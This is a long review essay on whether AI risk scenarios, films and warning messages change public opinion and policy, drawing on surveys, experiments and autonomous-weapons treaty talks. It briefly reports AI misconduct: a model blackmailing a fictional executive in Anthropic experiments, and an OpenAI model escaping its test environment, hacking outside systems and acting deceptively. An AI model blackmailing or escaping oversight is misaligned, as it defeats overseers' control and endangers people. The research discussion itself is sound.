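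The film did not change American opinion as a whole. If half of one tenth of adults became more worried, that is only about 5% of all adults, and many of them presumably became only slightly more worried. Asking people whether a film affected them is also a fairly weak test, because they may not know or may give the answer they think is expected.

In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues used a stronger design, questioning cinema-goers before and after the film. In *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), they reported that people came out more concerned about climate change and about unrelated environmental problems such as radioactive waste, but thought it less likely than before that climate change would cause extreme events. Many wanted to do something but didn't know what. Similarly, a German study by Fritz Reusswig and colleagues at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research found that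 audiences were somewhat less sure after the film that climate change would happen.

So a film can make people more worried and less convinced at once. The most likely explanation is that viewers who saw New York freeze in an afternoon decided this could not happen, and then became more doubtful about milder versions too. Anyone who centres a story on the most extreme outcome risks the same effect. This result is in some tension with Green and Brock's finding that readers absorb beliefs from a story whether or not it is labelled as fiction. Perhaps their story, about a stabbing in a shopping mall, was more believable than an instant ice age.

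The effects do not seem to have lasted long. Lowe and colleagues held focus groups about a month later and found that much of the urgency had worn off. Sol Hart and Leiserowitz showed in 2009 that traffic to websites about global warming rose while the film was in cinemas, which suggests that it briefly made people want to learn more. Hardly anyone had prepared something specific for viewers to do.

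The film had no apparent effect on policy either. In October 2003, seven months before its release, the US Senate rejected a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions by 55 votes to 43. In June 2005 it rejected a revised version by 60 votes to 38. The second bill lost some votes because it included support for nuclear power, so the results do not show that the film did harm. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that it made Congress more willing to limit emissions.

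### Slaughterbots and the Geneva talks

The short film *Slaughterbots* is the closest of these cases to recent AI risk scenarios, because it was about AI and was explicitly made to promote a treaty. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The film runs for under eight minutes and shows palm-sized drones that recognise a person, fly at their head and set off a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of the drones to kill politicians and students.

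Campaigners showed the film in Geneva in November 2017 to put pressure on diplomats meeting there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and a formal group of government experts met on the subject for the first time in 2017.

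Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on the American policy on autonomous weapons, thought the film failed as an argument for a ban. "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," he wrote in an article for *IEEE Spectrum* that his think tank, CNAS, republished in part as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He noted that the film had drawn over two million views and dozens of news stories within about a month.

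Scharre agreed that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence against them exists, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He called these "questionable, at best" and in some cases fanciful. He also thought terrorists could already get the basic technology, in which case a treaty between governments would not prevent the attacks in the film.

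Russell replied with his colleagues Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. According to the excerpts in *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), they argued that an arms race would itself shift power from states to groups that treaties and trade do not restrain. They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, and said that Scharre's doubts about a ban went against the historical record. They called it wishful thinking to believe that an unregulated arms race would make people safer.

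How much a treaty would do to stop terrorists depends on where they would get thousands of reliable drones. It would achieve little if they could build them from parts on sale to anyone, but if they needed weapons that some army had first designed, tested and manufactured in bulk, stopping the armies would stop most of the terrorists too. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre suggested that he and the people who had replied to him disagreed about how institutions would react at least as much as about the technology. The same is true of many arguments over *AI 2027*, where critics can accept that a dangerous system is possible and still expect governments or companies to respond better than they do in the story.

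Opponents of a ban also accused campaigners of frightening the public with science fiction. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and describe the results in an article for Good Authority. They asked some people about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Before giving their views on the weapons, half of the sample said which science fiction films and series they had seen, so that they had robots from films in mind when they answered. The other half were asked about the films and series afterwards.

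Neither change made a significant difference overall. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but this may only reflect what sort of person likes science fiction. Being reminded of science fiction first made the most devoted fans more opposed still. This effect is harder to attribute to people's tastes, which did not determine the order of the questions, but it comes from a small part of the sample. Young and Carpenter concluded that most people's fears are about the weapons themselves. When they asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

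The experiment tested a label and a reminder, so it provides little evidence of how people react just after watching *Slaughterbots*. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, which may matter more for protest movements than for diplomats. The fiction did not reduce people's trust in government or their belief that they could influence it.

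Years before *Slaughterbots*, Carpenter found that 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons, in an earlier survey, also of 1,000 people, that she describes in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Calling the weapons "killer robots" made no difference to support for a campaign against them, though Carpenter thought the phrase did help the campaign get into the news. The film's makers were therefore trying to persuade a public that mostly agreed with them already, and the governments that mattered most did not change their positions.

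The talks continued regardless. In 2019 the governments endorsed 11 guiding principles, none of them legally binding, and in 2021 they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. On 5 September 2026, almost nine years after the expert group first met, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. By then several countries were already developing and using weapons that could select and attack targets by themselves.

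The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so a few objections can block a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the countries that wanted a binding protocol.

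As a compromise, the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide only at the end whether the text should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners saw the compromise as the lowest common denominator (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

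Support for a treaty has grown. In November 2017 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 22 countries that wanted a ban. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the latest figure. The two counts are not quite comparable, since a binding instrument need not be a total ban, and JURIST describes the 98 as countries that support negotiations or are open to them. Crediting the film with the increase would be rash, because campaigners have lobbied governments continuously since 2013 and armies have used more and more autonomous drones in wars.

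This scenario has had a longer test than any other AI scenario aimed at a treaty. After nine years, it has public sympathy, the support of nearly 100 governments and an agreed definition, but no treaty. The countries with the most to gain from the weapons have not consented. Supporters could negotiate without them, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the strongest military powers would probably not join.

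### What carries over to AI

Trippenbach and colleagues advise against campaigning on extinction, but a film about nuclear annihilation succeeded. They argue that nuclear war, unlike an AI takeover, had a precedent and so was not abstract in 1983. Atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, schoolchildren had seen the pictures from Hiroshima, and millions of adults remembered the bombing of their own cities in the Second World War.

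This reasonably explains why *The Day After* felt real to its viewers, but the surveys did not show the large shift in public opinion that it is meant to explain. A precedent also seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a treaty. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in a war, whereas autonomous weapons are already in use and have no treaty of their own. The limited military value of blinding lasers probably mattered more, since states lost little by giving them up, and few people would say that states would lose little by giving up advanced AI.

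The two cases from 1983 also both depend on the reactions of Ronald Reagan, a former actor who watched films at weekends and liked to talk about them in meetings. Another president might have seen the same two films and done nothing. The cases show that a story can influence policy without first changing public opinion if it reaches the right person, which is the best reason to care whether senior politicians have read *AI 2027*. But two anecdotes about one man are weak evidence of how often this happens.

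These anecdotes are also the ones people remember. Other television dramas about nuclear weapons in the 1980s included the American *Special Bulletin*, about terrorists with a home-made bomb, and the British *Threads*, about a nuclear war. Hardly anyone claims that either changed a policy. Anyone who looks only at the famous cases will overestimate how likely a new scenario is to change policy.

An agreement on AI would be harder to reach than the INF Treaty. That treaty needed the consent of two governments, which had already been negotiating about a particular class of missile. Inspectors could count the missiles and watch workers destroy them, and no company expected to profit from selling them to the public. AI has more developers, and a trained model is a file that someone can copy. The companies that would have to stop are among the most valuable in the world. Most verification proposals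 concentrate on data centres because they are large and hard to hide.

Unlike the four films, *AI 2027* attaches dates to its events, so readers can compare it with the news. *The Day After* made no prediction that could come true short of a nuclear war, and audiences had largely stopped thinking about *The Day After Tomorrow* within weeks. A dated scenario can gain credibility if events begin to resemble it, or lose it quickly if they don't, and this could keep it in circulation long after the initial publicity. Its influence would then last longer than a film's, but would also depend more on whether its predictions prove correct.

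## Experiments on people who read AI risk messages

Researchers who study a famous film struggle to find people who missed it but are otherwise like the audience. Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who reads what, so any later difference between the groups should come from the text. Several experiments have tested warnings about AI, using texts that range from single sentences to eight-page packets, all much shorter than *AI 2027*. They mostly test whether readers believe a warning and whether they then want the government to act on it, which are two of the steps between publishing a document and reaching an international agreement.

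### Changing what people believe

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by writing that a model "thinks", affects readers' opinions. The wording hardly affected them, much as Young and Carpenter had found with the label "killer robots". This result would mean little if a single reading session could never change anyone's mind about AI, so they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet to check whether one could.

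In the first half of 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited 100 Americans with no background in computer science to read a packet of excerpts. The excerpts came from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about the technology, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on experiments in which its model Claude blackmailed a fictional executive. Hou and colleagues kept the 97 people who answered at least seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, and compared their opinions before and after reading.

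They report the results as Bayes factors, which compare two hypotheses by how probable each one makes the data. Here, one hypothesis is that answers did not change, and the other is that they changed by a modest amount, usually less than half a point on a five-point scale. A Bayes factor of 37 in favour of a change means that people's answers were 37 times as probable if there was a change as if there was none. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now put the odds at 37 to 1 in favour of a change. By convention, a factor below 3 in either direction is inconclusive.

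Hou and colleagues compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers, so this part of the study has no control group. But they also randomly assigned 718 other people to read neutral packets about chatbots or recommendation systems. The average changes in those groups allow a rough comparison, which they did not make.

| Topic | Bayes factor, Doomsday readers | Average change, Doomsday packet | Average change, four neutral packets |
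|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (lower is worse) | 147,324 for a change | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | 37 for a change | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans losing control of AI (higher is more worried) | 1.5 for no change | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| AI replacing human workers | 7 for no change | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 |

The first three topics use five-point scales, and the last runs from 0 to 1. The very large Bayes factor for AI's effect on society is strong evidence that opinions changed, but it doesn't measure the size of the change. The average fell by less than half a point. People who read the neutral packets became slightly more positive, so the Doomsday packet itself probably shifted views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing by about half a point each.

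People appeared less worried about losing control of AI after reading about AI catastrophes, almost certainly because the questions changed. Before reading, they were asked about such things as whether AI can influence opinions, which few would deny. Afterwards they were asked whether humans might be unable to turn off a sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, who ended up between 0.15 and 0.27 points more worried than people who read neutral texts about chatbots. The Doomsday packet may well have increased fear of losing control, but the evidence is weak.

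Opinions on whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other workers stayed the same, so the packet did not make people more pessimistic about AI in general. It also did not make them more likely to blame developers when an AI system causes harm. Hou and colleagues did not ask about regulation, and readers' views on it are hard to infer from their loss of confidence in safety testing. Someone who thinks testing does not work might want stricter limits on AI, or might decide that no rule will help.

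*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim, and the others gave statistics about the same problem. All the stories raised readers' concern, but those about one victim raised it more.

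The most compelling story was a hypothetical one, set in the future, about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The others came from news reports. So an invented future can worry people at least as much as a real event if they can picture somebody suffering in it. *AI 2027* doesn't use this effect, because its race ending kills everyone at once and follows no particular victim.

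### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction do damage even when people believe them. They argue that public attention is limited, and that newspaper pages and committee hearings about a hypothetical superintelligence could have covered harms that are happening now, such as biased decisions about real people, deepfake pornography and misinformation. They also argue that talk of extinction suits the AI companies because it shifts attention from what current products are doing to what future systems might do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of AI hype, and an editorial in *Nature* as examples.

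Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this argument in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some read five headlines, each with a few introductory lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in how sensational they were.

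The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in February it rose by 0.18 points, also on a five-point scale. In June, people in every group, including those who had just read about extinction, still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

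One result does support the critics. In May, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. After they corrected for this, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In June they repeated the measurement with a larger sample and found a nonsignificant rise of 0.11 points. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so any true fall among the June participants was probably smaller than 0.2 points. But the June sample was entirely American and half of the May sample was British, so a small distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

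This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or deepfakes. It is less relevant to the critics' main worry, which is about the attention of officials and journalists. Survey participants can rate both kinds of risk as serious, but a legislative committee with time for only a few hearings has to choose between them. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. To test the claim about officials, researchers would have to look at what committees, newspapers and funders dropped when they took up extinction.

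### Extinction against jobs and children

People can believe a warning and still find other warnings more urgent. To test this, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages. From each set, they picked the message most likely to make them act and the one least likely to. Acting could mean, for instance, signing a petition or contacting a representative.

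This technique is called maximum difference scaling. People have to pick the best and worst messages each time, so they can't rate everything as very important. A message scores well if people pick it as best more often than as worst. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the averages should be fairly precise.

Of the six message topics, jobs ranked first and children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while those about inequality and mental health did poorly. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

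Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why messages about extinction do badly. Reminders of death make people defensive (mortality avoidance), people underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps multiplying (exponential growth bias), and people engage more with what they can relate to their own lives (the self-reference effect). The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them. Their own results fit some of the explanations better than others.

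Mortality avoidance fits the results worst, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death, yet they did better than those on mental health and inequality. Focus group participants discussing children and AI repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues show that news in August 2025 of Raine's death led to a surge in searches for "AI suicide". People evidently pay attention to the death of a particular person, which matches Ward's result about single victims.

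The experiment provides little evidence about exponential growth bias. A one-sentence message is too short to describe growth, and nobody measured how well the participants understood compounding. A proper test would be to explain compounding to some readers before they read a scenario, then check whether they found the story more believable than other readers did.

The self-reference effect fits the results best, though not perfectly. Jobs and children are part of nearly everyone's life, but so are mental health and, for many people, inequality. The people most responsive to messages about jobs and children were those over 65 with adult children, few of whom are likely to lose a job to AI themselves. People without children ranked the children theme second. So if personal relevance explains the results, it has to include worry about other people. The wording of individual messages also mattered.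 One message, about a user whose AI therapist "made me doubt what's even real anymore", lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and three messages are a small sample for a theme.

The ranking is also only relative. Even if all 18 messages had been very persuasive, one would still have come last, so the result doesn't show that extinction messages have no effect or discourage people. People said which message would make them act, but nobody checked whether they acted. A single sentence about extinction also lacks the characters, plot and series of plausible steps that are supposed to make a scenario persuasive.

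Two of the paper's co-authors are from the Seismic Foundation, and a third works for Blue State, a communications agency. The paper supports Seismic's strategy of using public concern about jobs and children to pass rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This is a reason for caution, but the co-authors are not hostile to the extinction argument. They say that early warnings of "mortal danger" moved them to act, and conclude with some surprise that most people are different.

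A British study reached a similar result with longer texts. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an online essay, describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. Participants read about various AI harms and then said how willing they were to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. This makes it less likely that Trippenbach and colleagues' result was specific to American opinion or to the sentences they chose.

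Both studies came before the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI systems did some of the things that had previously happened only in stories. In July and August, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who rated messages moment by moment as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one storyline in favour of safety rules worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. It begins with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children. It then moves to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment, hacked outside systems and acted deceptively, and then to future catastrophes.

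Focus groups are small and these had no control group, so they can't show that the incident made extinction more persuasive. But the storyline suggests a way around the self-reference problem, because someone who has just heard about a model that really escaped can more easily imagine one that nobody can stop. If so, the result from October 2025 may already be out of date, and repeating the test with the same 18 messages would cost little.

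### Feeling close to a risk and supporting a policy

People can also feel that a danger concerns them without wanting a new law. Ashkinaze and colleagues found this in experiments with personal stories about a satellite attack and cuts to science funding. In each experiment, one comparison group read a ready-made story on the same subject, and the other used the study's AI writing system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

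The table shows the differences between groups in standard deviations. The last row is the second row minus the first. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not report or test this difference, so it is only approximate.

| Comparison | Science funding: feels close | Science funding: policy support | Satellites: feels close | Satellites: policy support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal story against ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
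| Personal story against irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Ready-made story against irrelevant writing | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

Compared with the ready-made story, policy support rose more than three times as much for satellites as for science funding, even though both risks came to feel closer by about the same amount. Something besides how close a risk feels must therefore affect whether people change their minds about policy.

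Ashkinaze and colleagues think the gap between the two experiments comes from how settled people's opinions were beforehand. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology predicted people's views on it much better. On this account, most people had never thought about protecting satellites and so had no opinion to defend. But the experiments did not vary how settled opinions were, and they asked different questions. The science funding experiment measured support with two questions, one about the benefits of American science and one about how much of the federal budget should go to medical research. The satellite experiment used seven, including whether people would vote against a politician who cut the funding. The different questions may explain some of the gap.

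The last row is the most relevant to published scenarios, because they are also ready-made stories that readers can't adapt to their own lives. The ready-made satellite story came from a NATO workshop and described how an attack would disrupt everyday life, so it is a fairly close match for an AI risk scenario. It apparently made the attack feel closer by about half a standard deviation but raised policy support by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The science story is a worse match because it described a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, not the effects of funding cuts.

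Comments from the people who wrote personal stories also offer lessons for writing scenarios. In the science experiment, the story's 14-month wait for a specialist was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints, since it helped some people imagine the problem and struck others as absurd. In the satellite experiment, over a third of the complaints were about plausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet opinions changed more in that experiment, so a story can apparently seem exaggerated to some readers and still persuade on average. Other people became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy that had caused it. *AI 2027* is less likely to cause this problem because government decisions drive its plot.

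A climate change experiment found a similar gap between people's feelings and their support for policy. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from an unnamed person in the future, or an AI-written letter presented as from their own future child. Both letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations than the report did, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations of real money to an environmental charity. Most Americans already have firm opinions on climate change too, which fits the explanation that Ashkinaze and colleagues prefer.

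Scenarios such as *AI 2027* also give dates to make the danger feel near. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a March 2024 experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and BaoBao Zhang tested the effect of such dates on 2,440 American adults. Three groups each read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive in a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a fourth group was given no date. The 2026 date was two years away, about as far off as 2027 was when *AI 2027* came out.

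UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that people who read about rapid AI progress expected automation somewhat sooner but hardly changed their policy preferences. Menon and Zhang concluded that beliefs about automation are "stubborn". The text participants read was short and concerned jobs, not extinction, so a detailed scenario might have more effect. But the result suggests that an early date for automation won't by itself make people demand new laws.

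Longer warnings about extinction can increase support for regulation, at least for a few minutes. Johanna Roniger tested this for a master's dissertation at Oxford, summarised in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*. Roniger randomly assigned about 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about how AI could cause a catastrophe. One article was only frightening, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

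The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the three articles were not significant. Readers of the hopeful article also found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was highest among readers of the frightening article.

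These results fit Witte's theory that a frightening message works better with a credible remedy. They also suggest that the best tone depends on the policy, since a pause appeals to people who are afraid and a regulator appeals to people who think regulation works. But the study used only one article of each type, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Roniger also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study is still the most relevant of these experiments to the wake-up call effect, because it compared people who read about AI extinction with people who did not and asked them about specific rules.

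The experiments suggest that a short text can change people's beliefs about AI fairly easily, but that its effect on policy support is smaller and less reliable. The Oxford result is an exception, since even the purely frightening article increased support for a regulator. But AI has been in the news much more since Roniger collected the data. If people's opinions about it have hardened, a scenario published now may have less effect on policy support than it would have had a few years ago.

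### Lawmakers, whole scenarios and lasting effects

The participants so far were members of the public, but a scenario might influence policy mainly through a few officials. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the only one of these experiments that was done on policymakers. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators in late 2021. Some emails contained a story about AI, others contained expert information, and the control emails only introduced the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links or signed up for a webinar.

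Stories increased engagement by 34% compared with the control email, and expert information increased it by 28%. The two did about equally well, although legislators might be expected to prefer facts on a technical subject. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged more, as did those in states with better-resourced legislatures. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economic competition. This differs from Schiff's finding that public discussion of AI influenced Congress's agenda only when it was about economics, but opening an email is a much smaller commitment than putting an issue on the agenda.

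The stories covered topics such as the growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). None of them were extinction scenarios. The study shows that a story can get a legislator's office to take a first look, but it did not measure what legislators believed or how they voted, and in many offices the person who clicked may have been an assistant.

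Evidence on international cooperation is even more limited. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment on 42 people recruited from an online group for readers of LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a favourite topic. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made an AI breakthrough. Everyone then estimated how likely the two countries were to cooperate in four ways. Imagining the crisis may have raised these estimates, which would be good news given the fear that such stories encourage a race. But with about 20 people in each group, a few unusual answers could produce the same result, and the estimates don't show whether participants wanted the two governments to cooperate.

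No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027* or any other full-length AI scenario, or to have given one to policymakers. The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed 89 people before and after a talk, but it had no control group and the audience was already worried. The experiments on AI warnings measured opinions right after people had read the text, so they did not test whether effects last for weeks. The urgency that British audiences felt after seeing the film *The Day After Tomorrow* had largely faded within a month.

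A full scenario could have a larger effect than these short texts, because a long story gives readers time to become absorbed and explains each step towards the disaster, or a smaller one, because each added step gives sceptical readers something else to reject. To measure the effect, researchers could have several thousand people read either *AI 2027* or an equally long article on another subject, then ask them a month later which problems they thought most important and which AI laws they supported. Giving some readers only the race ending and others only the slowdown ending would also show whether a hopeful outcome makes people more willing to support regulation or more willing to let their own country go ahead with AI development.

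## Public attention and opinion after major scenarios

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on full-length scenarios comes from publishers' counts of visitors and viewers, and from polls that asked Americans some of the same questions about AI before and after *AI 2027* came out.

### Readers and viewers

Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, and a podcast interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander had 166,000 views. A video version reached a larger audience on YouTube. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, released it in July 2025 as *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. The group wrote in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it wanted the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. The video's producers had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for their first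 long video, but it had 8.9 million by December 2025. Messinger and Floyd's *New Video* (2026) put the total above 10 million in March 2026.

Few of those viewers can have watched the whole video. By December they had watched 1.4 million hours, an average of about nine and a half minutes per view, or 29% of the video's length. At that average, no more than three in ten views could have been complete, even if all the others had ended immediately.

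Visits and views don't measure belief, since a reader who dismisses a scenario after one page counts the same as one who finishes it worried. Among people who rated the video, 97% clicked "like", but they had chosen both to watch it and to rate it. Critical commenters called it speculative or alarmist, or disliked how it portrayed the United States and China. The producers said they had no good data on who was watching or whether the video changed what anyone did.

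### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

A survey at Harvard University came closer to measuring belief. Attendees at an event on 11 March 2026 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, both before and after the event. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book in which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. He then talked for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

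*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. These figures make the change look larger than it was, because people chose between seven ranges and the median answer moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Newcomers changed their minds most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

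| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues found the same pattern with stories about satellites and science funding, where people with less settled opinions changed their views more. The fall among experts is weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

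Self-selection makes it hard to apply these results to other people. People who attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title are unusual, and their median estimate was already 50% before it began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%, although respondents to the Harvard version were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. The results may also overstate how persuasive the talk was, because 40 of the 129 people who filled out the first survey could not be matched to a second one, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed.

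The survey also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness to the speaker, or because spending an hour on any frightening subject makes disaster seem more likely. To separate these effects from the effect of the argument, the organisers could have assigned seats by lottery and also surveyed the people who didn't get one.

### Strong opinions, low salience

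Most Americans favoured regulating AI well before *AI 2027*. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found broad support for regulation in a nationally representative survey from 2023, which asked about both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. In a YouGov poll in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

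AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, conducted the most recent detailed poll, interviewing 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The public therefore seems to find control more appealing than race framing, which presents AI as a contest that one country must win.

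These polls measure opinion. Gallup measures salience by regularly asking Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Respondents can give more than one answer, and interviewers don't read out a list that might remind them of AI. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and 10% immigration, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Only 1% named the "advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI. Some people who worry about AI may have said "jobs", but unemployment and jobs together also got only 1%.

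Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI in answer to this question in 2027, even with AI systems able to hack on their own. This was partly because the most frightening capabilities would stay secret, and partly because an issue can worry many people and still score low in the poll, as climate change recently had at 1%. In their scenario, the figure for AI reaches 20% only after the leak about Agent-4.

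The same gap appeared before the 2026 midterm elections. A week before the vote, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' leading priorities. When Punchbowl News surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring for *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% included inflation among the three issues they thought would matter most to voters, while 6% included AI or data centres. The staffers were guessing about voters, but a legislator who gets this advice has little reason to spend much time on superintelligence.

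People can still care a great deal about AI when it affects the place where they live. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) mentions a poll in which 72% opposed having an AI data centre in their community. Someone who signs a petition about a data centre's noise or electricity use is politically active on AI but may have no view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

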